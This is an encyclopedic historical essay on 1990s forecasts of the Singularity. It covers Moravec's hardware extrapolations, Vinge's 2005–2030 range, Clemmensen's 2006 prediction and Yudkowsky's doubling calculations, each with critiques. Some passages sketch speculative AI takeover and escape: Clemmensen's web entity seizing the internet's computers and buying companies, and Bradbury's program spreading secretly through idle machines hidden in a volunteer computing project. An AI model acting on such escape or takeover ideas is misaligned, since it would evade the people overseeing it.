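# Early forecasts that superintelligence would arrive in the 2000s and 2010s

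## The idea of the Singularity and its first dates, 1965 to 1995

The technological Singularity is the hypothetical creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the very rapid change that would follow from it. In the same literature, a superintelligence is a mind well beyond the best human minds in practically every intellectual task, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else does not qualify.

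In the 1990s a few writers predicted the year the Singularity would arrive. Most of them were Extropians, members of a transhumanist movement that wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and they argued about the dates on an email list. Some named 2005, 2008 or 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known people warning about the dangers of AI, for a time named 2021. These writers drew on earlier work, taking the idea of a runaway growth in machine intelligence from the statistician I. J. Good, the usual way of calculating a year from the roboticist Hans Moravec, and the word "Singularity" and a range of years from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

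### Good's intelligence explosion

Good had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote of an "explosion" that would begin once people set a good enough machine to designing a better one. He left open whether it would end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

Later writers mostly quote a longer paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1964), which came out in print in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this the "intelligence explosion". The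 first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Much of this follows from the definition, since a machine that beats people at everything beats them at machine design. Building the first one is the harder problem. The physicist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good thought this overlooked the intelligence explosion. If someone could build such a machine, he argued, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about twice the money. He had reasoned similarly in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he said the main problem was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small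 lizard. Matching a baby would cost many times more, but matching a baby Newton would cost only a little more than that.

In that 1962 essay, Good also guessed a year, 1978, "for what it is worth". He explained his estimate of the cost, noting that the brain has some ten billion neurons, but gave no reason for the year. By 1964 he had dropped the single year and wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. This weaker claim gave a better-than-even chance over some 36 years, and he included it among conclusions he described as mainly his own opinions. He also now expected the feats of people working closely with computers to attract large grants by about 1980, which is hard to reconcile with a finished machine in 1978.

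Whether intelligence runs away depends on how much each gain adds to the next. Moravec later expressed this in a simple model, which Hal Finney, a programmer, quoted and discussed on the Extropians list in *Re: Hans Moravec* (Finney 1999). In the model, W is the world's knowledge and V its total computing power. If the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, then V = W². People without computers add knowledge at a constant rate, which Moravec set at 1, and computers add it in proportion to their power. That gives dW/dt = W² + 1, whose solution, W = tan(t), goes to infinity at t = π/2. Knowledge therefore becomes infinite in a finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. The equations yield no date, because they don't fix how many years one unit of t lasts. Finney also doubted the central assumption that knowledge would keep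 growing in proportion to computing power, because he expected diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating ever more computers and people to prevent it.

### Moravec's crossing lines

To derive a date from an argument like Good's, a forecaster needs a measurable quantity that is approaching a known threshold. Moravec chose computing power. He had spent the 1970s at Stanford trying to make a robot see. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalled that one view through the robot's camera was a mosaic of a million points. The laboratory's computer needed seconds just to touch every point and hours to match the views from two eyes, while human vision does vastly more every tenth of a second. He concluded that AI needed about a million times more computing power than it had.

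Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) turned this into a calculation, and *The Universal Robot*, his paper from the early 1990s, briefly sets out the first steps. He began with the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. Its four layers of nerve cells detect edges and motion, as do the programs engineers write for robot vision. To match the retina's results at the same speed, those programs would need about a billion computations per second, the power of a Cray 2, then one of the fastest computers in the world. He then scaled this figure up to the whole brain by the number of neurons and got ten trillion operations per second, or ten thousand Crays.

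The last step was the price of computing. By Moravec's figures, machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. If that goes on, anyone can work out how long a given sum of money will take to buy a brain's worth of computing:

years to wait = 20 × log₁₀(power needed ÷ power the money buys today) ÷ 3

*Mind Children* gave the answer for two budgets. In the passage that Finney quoted from the book, a supercomputer costing $10 million would have the necessary power before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would have it by 2030. Moravec made both dates conditional on the rate of improvement continuing into the next century. They are two readings of one line. The second machine costs ten thousand times less than the first, and at a thousandfold every twenty years such a fall takes about 27 years, which fits if the supercomputer arrives a few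 years into the 2000s. (Moravec's own later accounts of the book mention a $10,000 computer and not a $1,000 one, so his memory and the printed sentence disagree.)

Moravec could be relaxed about his estimate of the brain's computing power because, under the formula, a tenfold error moves the date by less than seven years. He revised the estimate for his next book, *Robot* (1998), scaling from retina to brain by volume instead of by neuron count, and it rose tenfold to 100 trillion operations per second. Moravec (2004) explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the cost of computing had meanwhile begun to fall faster, which made up for much of the difference. Bostrom (1997) used the same kind of reasoning in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, combining an estimate of the brain's capacity with Moore's law, the regular growth in the power of computer chips.

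The supercomputer that *Mind Children* forecast arrived early and cost less than predicted. Moravec reported that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured over ten trillion operations per second. The machine had nothing like a human mind, because nobody knew what program to run on it.

John McCarthy, who founded the Stanford AI laboratory and was Moravec's adviser, had seen this gap long before. The two disagreed for years about how much AI depended on computing power. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a response to an early draft, McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also believed that existing computers could reach human level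 if someone programmed them well enough. Together, these opinions imply that no one can predict the year of human-level AI from the price of computing, although McCarthy granted that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase. A decade later, he read the manuscript of *Mind Children* for Harvard University Press and recommended it. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he found the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate", and asked Moravec to be franker about the wishful thinking elsewhere in the book.

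In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec proposed to develop the software by copying the order in which animal minds evolved, adding abilities to working robots a few at a time. The first generation, around 2000 to 2010, would have the brainpower of a reptile. The second would learn from reward and punishment like a small mammal, and the third would rehearse its actions in simulation and might be as smart as a monkey. Humanlike reasoning would come between 2030 and 2040. This is a real research programme, but its dates are again based on hardware. Moravec said in the 1998 preface that the even spacing came from matching each animal's brain to the steady rise of computer power, so the schedule assumes that software will keep pace. He admitted there that his time scale was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

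Moravec's earlier dates had already slipped. In the magazine article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) called for a crash programme that might reach humanlike performance in as little as ten years by wiring together millions of microprocessors. Updates of the article gave twenty years, and *Mind Children* gave forty. Part of the slip came from the budget, since the 1978 figure assumed that somebody would spend billions of dollars and nobody did. Finney, comparing the 1988 book with a newer prediction of human-level machines by 2040, joked that Moravec had pushed AI back by ten to thirty years in about ten years, "not a very encouraging rate of progress". The comparison is slightly unfair because the dates Finney took from the book are for sufficient computing power, while the 2040 date is for the intelligence itself.

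### Vinge's range

Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He called the arrival of superhuman intelligence a singularity because existing models of the future stop working there. He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s, when he spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, rather than the superhuman intellect that Vinge considered essential.

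Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. Links between people and computers might grow so close that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the natural brain. Vinge suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building an artificial mind from nothing, and he thought the Internet might reach superhuman intelligence first. His forecast therefore covered more than AI, and anyone scoring it has to decide what would count as a network waking up.

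Vinge's essay gives more than one date. In the abstract, he predicts the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", or by 2023. The journalist Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. To avoid being similarly vague, Vinge wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." Later he says he would feel more comfortable looking at these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty", which suggests a date nearer 2013. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed version for the *Whole Earth Review*, kept the same range. He attached no probability to it, and "surprised" could mean a one-in-five chance of being wrong or one in a hundred. Extropians were disputing his timing within a few years, and Vinge returned to the range as the dates drew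 closer.

Vinge based his forecast largely on computer hardware. Three of his four routes depend on it, and it had improved along "an amazingly steady curve", for which he cited *Mind Children*. He also described an August 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's own range is nearly the same, though he does not say he took it from there. One minority at the workshop thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, so the gap might be a factor of ten billion. At Moravec's rate of improvement, the first gap would close in twenty years and the second in nearly seventy.

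Vinge took the pessimistic case seriously. If it was right, he wrote, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed for each new generation of chips, and the Singularity might never come. He also expected writing the software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. But if hardware might not match the brain until 2032, and the software might come later still, he had no strong reason to be surprised by a date after 2030. The other routes to superintelligence partly justify his range, though he offered no separate timetable for any of them.

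### The Extropians and their list

The Extropians were the most eager readers of these ideas. Max More, a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to California, led the movement. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, dated the magazine *Extropy* to 1988 and the email list to 1991, and described the aim as using technology to overcome biological, psychological and cultural limits. Besides machine intelligence, the magazine covered smart drugs, artificial wombs, electronic money and how to abolish income tax. The Observer (1995) described a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians, some of them crammed into an apartment in Culver City. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* lists Moravec's *Mind Children* among the ten basic books, alongside *Engines of Creation*, in which Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, the building of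 machines and materials atom by atom.

The community was small. According to *The Subculture*, an account of the movement's early years, it grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred around the time that More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute. More recalled in a piece for Roots of Progress that two graduate students had started the institute with no money. The list could be very quiet. In *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, Wilson (1994) passed on figures showing 24 messages from 21 people between 23 May and 3 June 1994, but remarked that traffic had dropped off. The group still had influence beyond its membership. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI, gave the keynote at its second conference in June 1995, and the economist Robin Hanson was a regular on the list.

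Some Extropians cared about the Singularity more than anything else in the movement's programme. Extropians usually credit the word "singularitarian" to a member named Mark Plus, who used it around 1991 for anyone who believed that a Singularity was coming. Over the decade, the meaning narrowed to someone who thinks the Singularity is likely and desirable and works to bring it about. Singularitarians planning a project needed at least a rough idea of the year, while Extropians who had joined for life extension or free-market economics could leave it open.

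## Dan Clemmensen's 1996 forecast of a singularity within ten years

In 1996 Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who worked on data communications equipment, predicted that the Singularity would come within ten years. This was one of the earliest dates that anyone on the Extropians list committed to, and he still defended it when 2006 was less than five years away. He had explained his reasoning in a short paper just before he chose the year. The paper survives because Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who took part in the list's debates, kept a copy and reposted it in 2002, when Clemmensen believed it was lost.

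### How the web would wake up

Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, argued that technical progress has sped up since at least the Renaissance because more people contribute to it, each of them spends less time on necessities, and better tools help people make still better tools. He added that an invention occasionally crosses a threshold and raises the rate of progress itself, as the printing press and the computer did. The Singularity would be another such threshold, followed in rapid succession by the equivalent of many more. He offered this as an analogy and warned readers not to take it for even a rough mathematical model. The analogy could hardly have produced a date, since the two inventions he named are about five hundred years apart. He said only that the Singularity would come "in the near future".

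He then went through the technologies that might set it off. He thought genetic engineering was too slow. Implants linking brains to computers would help only if the brain had untapped potential, which nobody had shown. AI research had been "disappointing", at least in its traditional form. He had more faith in nanotechnology, where the threshold would be an assembler, a device that could build other devices with atomic precision, including more assemblers. In September 1996 Clemmensen told the list that he had read *Nanosystems*, Drexler's technical book, and found it convincing apart from the thermodynamics, which he couldn't judge. He considered it proven in theory that one assembler would lead to a factory and one factory to another, but admitted that nobody had proved people could build the first assembler or write capable design software for it.

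In the route Clemmensen favoured, the first superhuman entity would consist of one or more people working with software on the internet. He called it the ">Web". It would need to be only modestly more intelligent than the cleverest human, with intelligence defined as "technical creativity". The people would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions. The computers would store and retrieve information, calculate, search for correlations and present the results. This route needed no nanotechnology or thinking machine, and dividing the work this way was supposed to avoid any breakthrough in AI or neuroscience. Engineers could develop the parts one at a time because each had an immediate practical use.

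Clemmensen thought the hardware of 1996 was probably good enough. Games such as *Doom* already showed moving pictures as fast as a player could take them in, and a joystick and microphone could convey decisions as fast as anyone could make them. In 2002 he remembered having thought that new peripherals were necessary, but in the paper he treats them as refinements. "The software is the hard part", he wrote. It would have to turn an abstract problem with many dimensions into a scene with three dimensions of space and one of time, use colour, texture and virtual objects to represent the rest, and keep the scene consistent with the user's joystick movements. It would also need better tools for programming and decision support. He admitted he didn't know "a whole lot" about decision support, which he had looked up on the search engine AltaVista.

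Clemmensen predicted that the >Web, once it existed, would need "a few hours at most" to rewrite its own software to make the best possible use of every computer it could reach, probably the whole internet. It would then buy control of suitable companies, send them designs for automated machine tools, and use those tools to make more. An organiser with human-level intelligence would need between a few days and three weeks for this, but the >Web might need only hours. After that it could build assemblers, and Clemmensen declined to predict anything further.

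These hours and weeks measure how long the change would take once it began. He gave no figure for how long people would first need to write the difficult software. He suggested that somebody list the possible routes and estimate the time and effort each would take, which would have produced a forecast, but he left this as a future project.

The design also has a problem. If a person makes the decisions, that person soon becomes the slowest part, because rewriting the software can't make a human think a thousand times faster. In May 1998 Clemmensen acknowledged that the entity might choose to drop its human component. But then the computers would have to set goals and recognise patterns themselves, which is the AI that the partnership was meant to make unnecessary. He thought there was almost no chance that the first superintelligence would be a pure AI, yet his timetable of hours seems to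 require one very soon afterwards.

### Whether improvement would run away

Robin Hanson challenged Clemmensen on the feedback in September 1996. Hanson wrote that people, companies and nations can all change themselves rapidly, but that *useful* rapid change is a lot harder, and that Clemmensen had given no reason to expect it here. Clemmensen answered that people lack a basic understanding of human thought, so they have nothing firm to build on when they try to improve it. He argued that they do understand computers, so an entity that was largely computer could understand and reprogram itself. He expected "a long series of 'big wins'" because computing capability had been doubling every 18 months for about thirty years.

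Hanson agreed that the doubling would probably continue but doubted that it depended much on how clever the researchers were. If it did, he argued, companies would pay a higher premium for the cleverest ones. He thought good ideas were plentiful and most of the expense was in the "grunge work" of trying them out. How much of that work got done depended on the size of the world market for computers. He expected artificial minds to speed up growth but not to cause a sudden jump.

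Hanson's argument is stronger on the evidence Clemmensen offered. An entire industry with factories and customers produced the thirty-year trend, while the >Web was supposed to transform itself in an afternoon by changing software alone. Hanson's point about hiring is weaker, because differences among human researchers are little guide to a mind far outside the human range. But Clemmensen needed a reason to expect the runaway within ten years, and a steady doubling isn't one. Doubling every 18 months produces a hundredfold improvement in a decade. In July 1998 Clemmensen told the list that twenty years of Moore's law would produce a millionfold improvement, but at the doubling time he had given Hanson, the improvement would be about 10,000-fold.

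Anders Sandberg, another regular on the list, objected to the suddenness. He expected people to build subhuman minds first, then human-level ones, then better ones, and to learn about the dangers on the way. Clemmensen granted that this was plausible but thought a lone experimenter with a workstation and "a bunch of software" more likely. His scenario had almost none of these intermediate stages for an observer to look for, which became more awkward as 2006 approached.

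### Where the ten years came from

In October 1997, Clemmensen wrote that he had made the prediction in May 1996, the month after the paper's last update. He was describing *The Spike*, Broderick's book about the Singularity, which drew on the list's discussions and quoted him at length. He called himself "the most radical" believer in the Singularity. Yudkowsky disputed this because both of them thought it could happen at any time, and later in the thread he calculated his own date, 2008. Clemmensen replied that finding Yudkowsky's work had made him feel less like a religious crank, because the two had reached their conclusions independently. But both had taken the idea from Vinge, so their agreement was weaker evidence than he supposed.

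Clemmensen was much surer that the Singularity would happen than he was of the year. In the same reply he remarked that politics wouldn't change much before the Singularity "even if the event occurs in 2025". In April 1999 he wrote that the Singularity was inevitable but its timing was not, and that people should bring it forward for the sake of those who would otherwise die before it arrived. On that view the year depended partly on how hard people tried, a factor left out of a fixed ten-year limit.

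Clemmensen left the list for a few years and came back in July 2001, when he was working for a company building a very large internet router. Clemmensen (2001), in *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen*, repeated that the Singularity would occur "no later than 2006". This is a stronger claim than naming 2006 as the most probable year, which could still leave a good chance of a later date. He then recalled having said that people should disregard any prediction more than a year ahead, a rule that would have excluded his own forecast until 2005. He also joked that only the cable and telephone companies could delay the Singularity, as he had just waited four years for a connection.

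In October 2001 Spike Jones, a member who expected to wait about another 50 years, asked whether there was a term for people who make no plans more than eight or ten years ahead. Clemmensen replied that he was "still on track for 2006" but that he and his wife were saving for retirement in about 2015 and for their youngest daughter to start college in 2008. He explained that his projection might be wrong, and that if it was right, money would mean nothing. His saving is therefore weak evidence of how confident he was, because even someone 95% sure of 2006 would have reason to save for the 5% chance of being wrong.

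### The defence of January 2002

In January 2002 Rafal Smigrodzki, another member, referred on the list to a Singularity "as predicted in 2006". Yudkowsky replied that Clemmensen was the only person he knew of who had predicted this. In *When Singularity?*, Smigrodzki (2002) admitted he had thought the prediction was Yudkowsky's. Clemmensen then warned people to be careful with the date. He called it "arbitrary" because he had simply said in 1996 that the Singularity would happen within ten years. He still believed he was right, and gave three reasons.

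One of his arguments was that other forecasters were moving toward his view. As far as he could tell, everyone who had changed a prediction had moved it earlier. A few months before, he had put most mainstream dates between 2020 and 2050 and the newer ones between 2015 and 2020. The claim fits Yudkowsky, who had first named 2021, but not Moravec, whose dates had moved later for two decades. Because Clemmensen's date was earlier than nearly everyone else's, almost any move to an earlier year brought a forecaster closer to him, even one who thought 2006 absurd. The newer dates he cited were still at least nine years after his own. A general shift to later dates would have counted against this argument, but it would have been evidence about futurists' opinions, not necessarily about what engineers were building.

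Clemmensen also argued that if exponential change drives the Singularity, the data won't become obvious to most people until it has nearly arrived. Robert Bradbury, a fellow Extropian who followed genomics closely, wasn't convinced. In *Singularity and AIs*, Bradbury (2002) pointed out that processor speed, data storage and communications bandwidth were all following fairly predictable curves. The jumps he did see came early. For instance, the study of how proteins interact had just advanced suddenly because a company had automated the laboratory work, and he expected steadier growth from then on. He thought most people would miss the Singularity coming because they didn't know which signs to look for. Clemmensen had once been closer to this view. In July 1998 he told the list that scientists of 1898 could be excused for not seeing the curve, but that his own contemporaries could not.

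Bradbury is right that a steady exponential gives plenty of warning to anyone who measures it. A quantity that doubles every 18 months and reaches the critical level at the end of 2006 would already have been at about a tenth of that level in January 2002. But nobody could check this, because Clemmensen never proposed a way to measure technical creativity, the quantity that mattered in his theory. Measuring computing power instead wouldn't have helped, because he thought there was already enough of it.

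Clemmensen's remaining argument, which did not rely on curves, compared the internet to supercooled water. He had been making the comparison since at least October 1997, when he wrote that the web had, or would soon have, enough hardware for a superhuman intelligence. Water below its freezing point can stay liquid until a slight disturbance turns it to ice at once, and he argued that the right software would transform the web just as suddenly. In the 2002 version of the argument, one person or a small group could make the breakthrough without warning, and the breakthrough needed would shrink as computing power grew.

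This theory is the hardest of the three to test. It predicts no visible change until the singularity begins, so the lack of any visible approach in 2003 or 2005 couldn't count against it. It also fits 2060 as well as 2006, since it doesn't estimate how large the required breakthrough was in 1996 or how quickly it was shrinking. And it is hard to reconcile with Clemmensen's August 2001 statement that the Singularity was a "simple forward extrapolation of well-understood phenomena", because extrapolating a gradual trend can't show when a sudden change will happen.

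His earlier messages suggest a test of the forecast, though he never proposed it. In 1996 he told Hanson that companies which use their own computers to design the next computer, or their own programming tools to write the next tools, were primitive precursors of the >Web. If the breakthrough needed was shrinking every year, such companies should have been getting closer to a runaway, and each set of tools should have noticeably shortened the work on the next. Several years without such a speed-up would have been evidence against 2006. In 1998 he called productivity in hardware and software development "horrible" and took this as a sign of how much room there was for a breakthrough, but it could as easily have meant that the breakthrough was far off.

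Bradbury accepted that the breakthrough needed would get smaller, and he expected human-level hardware before 2006 in IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer, which would still fill a room. Following Moravec and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, he thought clever algorithms might speed up such a mind by only ten to a hundred times. It could then improve no further until people built it better hardware or nanotechnology allowed it to make its own. The only smooth path he saw was for a program to spread secretly through idle computers on the internet, perhaps hidden in a volunteer computing project such as SETI@home. Even then, slow connections would hold it back, and people who noticed might unplug their machines.

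Bradbury estimated that small groups would have the computing power of a human mind between 2010 and 2015, and that the chance of self-improving AI would then rise a good deal. He agreed that 2006 was not ridiculous but thought 2016 "a better date". He at least identified an obstacle that somebody could investigate, the limit on how much a mind can improve through software alone on fixed hardware. But he still based his own date on the price of computing, and he explained no better than Clemmensen who would write the program.

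The year 2006 ended without a Singularity, so the forecast, as worded in July 2001, had failed. Clemmensen's last known defence of the date is his message of January 2002, and no comment by him from 2006 or later is known. He may well have commented elsewhere. The online archive that preserves most of his messages to the Extropians dates from November 2002, four years before the deadline.

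## Yudkowsky's 1996 essay and the date 2021

In November 1996, six months after Clemmensen's ten-year forecast, Eliezer Yudkowsky published the essay "Staring into the Singularity" on the web. Born in 1979, he was a self-taught teenager whose main background was in programming. He announced the essay in *Sites* (Yudkowsky 1996), a message to the Extropians list dated 18 November, together with "Algernon's Law", a guide to enhancing human intelligence with existing technology. He thought both would interest "all humans on the planet Earth".

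Yudkowsky wrote the essay mainly to convince readers that they could not comprehend minds smarter than their own, which he called Powers, and that it was therefore futile to discuss life after the Singularity. That left an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. In *PHIL*, a pseudonymous reply posted eleven days later, Twirlip of Greymist (1996) saw the belief in such Powers as nothing more than religious faith. Yudkowsky's claims about the Powers don't imply when they would arrive. He got his dates from a short calculation about computing speed.

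### The shrinking doublings

Yudkowsky had posted this calculation to the list in four lines two days before he announced the essay. Hanson had suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to make each improvement. Yudkowsky replied that his argument didn't depend on anyone getting smarter, because faster computers would be enough.

He began from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. Human researchers bring this about, and they think no faster from one decade to the next, so each doubling takes two years of a researcher's work. Now suppose that the researchers are programs as capable as people, running on the computers they are trying to improve. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast and fit the next two years of work into one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months,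 and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After n doublings, the machines run 2ⁿ times as fast and 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. The total never exceeds four years, so speed goes to infinity at a definite time. Knowledge does the same in Moravec's equations, but Yudkowsky's version has the advantage of giving the time in years.

The sum is correct. If the premises hold, the runaway comes four years after computers can do the work of human researchers, or three years if a doubling takes 18 months. But the sum doesn't show when those years begin, so any calendar date depends almost entirely on a separate forecast of when human-level AI will exist.

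### What has to be true for the doublings to shrink

The calculation assumes that only the researchers' thinking time limits progress. The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half and the twentieth about two minutes, and in that time somebody would have to manufacture the new chips, test them and move the researchers onto them. If each doubling instead needed 18 months of thought and six months of factory work that no amount of thought could shorten, the doublings would take 24 months, 15 months, 10½ months and so on, approaching but never reaching six months. Computers would eventually become four times faster every year, a startling rate, but their speed would never become infinite.

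The calculation also depends on hardware continuing to improve. Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, argued that even in 1996 hardware was not improving steadily, since memory bandwidth was "rising hardly at all". He expected performance to jump when massively parallel machines became common, then stop improving at the limits of photolithography, the optical process for printing chips, until nanotechnology arrived. He also objected to treating a mathematical infinity as the Singularity, which he considered only a "fuzzy picture" of a future too different to predict.

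Hanson objected that computing power is not the same as smartness and that Yudkowsky had not shown why it should double every two subjective years. William Kitchen thought the first objection missed the point, because the argument starts with computers that already have human-level intelligence and depends only on speed after that. He agreed with the second. He wrote that chip designers already relied on computers for simulation, layout and error checking, and that there were many more designers than a few decades earlier. The effort behind each doubling had therefore grown, but the doublings had not sped up to match. Kitchen expected that intelligent machines would perhaps shorten the doubling time, but that it would then stay constant.

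This is the most serious objection. Suppose each doubling requires k times as much research as the one before. Because the researchers' speed also doubles each time, each doubling takes k/2 times as long as the last. Yudkowsky assumed that k is 1. If k is 1.5, the infinite series of doublings still ends, but after eight years. If k is 2, every doubling still takes two years and there is no runaway. Yudkowsky had told Hanson that "recursive Moore's Law" could outrun any task, however its difficulty grew, but that holds only if designing faster computers doesn't itself get harder.

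Nobody in these exchanges knew what k was. In *Singularity*, a message to the list that September, Hanson (1998) quoted the essay's calculation and called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He wasn't sure whose thinking was supposed to drive the doublings. If it was all of humanity's, computing hardware should have improved during the long period when the population grew greatly, but it did not. If it was only computer researchers', the doubling time should have shrunk as the field expanded. Hanson believed it had not, though he asked whether anyone had figures. Damien Sullivan added that each chip already helped engineers design the next, and he didn't see why more of the same would be explosive instead of exponential.

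In his reply, Yudkowsky wrote that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, and that as an actual scenario it "does not describe a plausible situation". He conceded that he had no justification for letting the doublings continue forever or for assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as people. He still defended it as a lower bound, because it ignored nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. Hanson replied that it might be "greatly optimistic on other counts", and that Yudkowsky had to answer those criticisms before anyone could accept it as a lower bound. Hanson was right, because a forecast that leaves out some helpful factors and some obstacles could be wrong in either direction.

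Hanson also complained that this was the most technical argument about timing he could find on Yudkowsky's pages. Yudkowsky refused to supply a better one, although his essay had given a specific year. He wrote that he could fake a graph from past trends, but it would be "a statistical lie", and he had enough confidence in his rough models without it.

### The letter of November 1996

Yudkowsky's earliest surviving calculation of a year is in *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky 1996), a letter dated 28 November. He wrote it to someone who had praised nanotechnology in a *Fortune* interview, and posted the text to the list. He was annoyed that other Extropians had talked about introducing themselves to this person but none had done it. He explained that nanotechnology mattered more for enhancing intelligence than for material wealth, then gave a "Quick Intro To The Singularity" in six numbered lines.

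The doubling time in these lines is 18 months. Michael Lorrey had corrected him on this ten days earlier, and Bostrom explained that two years was the older figure and had been out of date for about fifteen years. Yudkowsky put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second and current computers at 10¹², and concluded that the Singularity would occur "in approximately 2025". The steps he left out are easy to fill in:

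- Computers had to become 10¹⁷ ÷ 10¹² = 100,000 times faster, which is about 16.6 doublings.
- At 18 months each, 16.6 doublings take just under 25 years, so computers match the brain in the autumn of 2021.
- The shrinking doublings add three years, which gives late 2024, or roughly 2025.

This is Moravec's hardware method with three years added at the end, and the result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. Each factor of ten in that estimate moves the date by five years. Moravec's 1988 estimate was 10¹³, ten thousand times lower than Yudkowsky's. With that figure, the same calculation gives late 2001 for computers matching the brain and late 2004 for the Singularity. The figure of 10¹² for computers was roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers of the time, so by 2021 one such machine would equal one brain, but the doubling times would shrink only if there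 were enough artificial researchers to replace all those in the computer industry.

The calculation also allows no time for writing the software, even though Yudkowsky then thought the software might be beyond any ordinary person. In a message of 2 December, he listed the things to work on as intelligence enhancement, nanotechnology, faster computers and AI, in that order, because he didn't think "an unenhanced human" could design anything as complex as an AI. On his own view, somebody had to enhance human intelligence before 2021, but the calculation doesn't estimate how long that would take. By September 1998 he had changed his mind. He told Hanson that, with a brain's worth of computing power and a Manhattan Project to assist him, he could build a transhuman intelligence himself within five years.

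He presented all this with an unusual mixture of certainty and doubt. He told the recipient of the letter that "human history ends in less than thirty years", and a few lines later called his own arguments "totally implausible". He explained that they were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria doesn't outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think. In other words, he knew that exponential growth usually runs into a limit, but expected intelligence to find ways around it. He was less modest with the other Extropians. In the December message he admitted that he might not be right, then wrote "if I say you're wrong, you're almost certainly wrong".

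He also saw the date as publicity. At the end of November he asked the list to help write a form letter introducing the Singularity to newcomers, and proposed the title "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough", with the year included "to emphasize immediate importance". Finney agreed that it might have dramatic impact but thought the timing very uncertain. He wrote that people had been predicting breakthroughs in AI since the 1950s, with almost no progress. He also observed that if everyone thought and lived ten times as fast, they would notice no acceleration, because only someone left outside would see more happen between ticks of the clock. Within a few days Yudkowsky replied that the changes might come "before the turn of the century, quite possibly", as he had also said on his web page. The 2025 date came from a calculation that he considered too slow, so it was not necessarily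 the year he thought most probable.

### When the essay acquired the year 2021

Encyclopedias often credit the 1996 essay with predicting that the Singularity would occur in 2021, but most people have read a later version of the text. Readers commenting on the LessWrong post *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* noticed that the supposedly 1996 essay mentions the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. The earliest copy one of them could find had been updated that year. Yudkowsky kept revising the essay until *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), dated 27 May 2001.

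The oldest known quotation of the essay's calculation is in Hanson's message of September 1998. In the quoted passage, computers reach human equivalence "at around 2035" at the old rate of progress, and the doublings go to infinity four years later. The year 2021 does not appear. Hanson left out Yudkowsky's figure for the computing power of a human brain, so the 2035 date can't be checked from the quotation. If computer speed doubled every two years from 1996, that date would mean that computers in 1996 were about 500,000 times too slow.

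The later wording appears in an October 2005 blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), which copied it from Yudkowsky's site, presumably from the last version. In this text Yudkowsky tells readers to plug in current computing speeds, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, "and the numbers match in: 2021". Computers would therefore equal the brain's raw processing power in 2021. Even if human-level programs appeared as soon as the hardware was ready, the two-year doublings in the same passage would put the Singularity four years later, in 2025.

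| Text | Doubling time | Computers match the brain | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, November 1996 | 18 months | 2021 (implied) | about 2025 |
| Essay as Hanson quoted it, September 1998 | 2 years | about 2035 | about 2039 (implied) |
| Essay as Papworth quoted it, October 2005 | 2 years | 2021 | 2025 (implied) |

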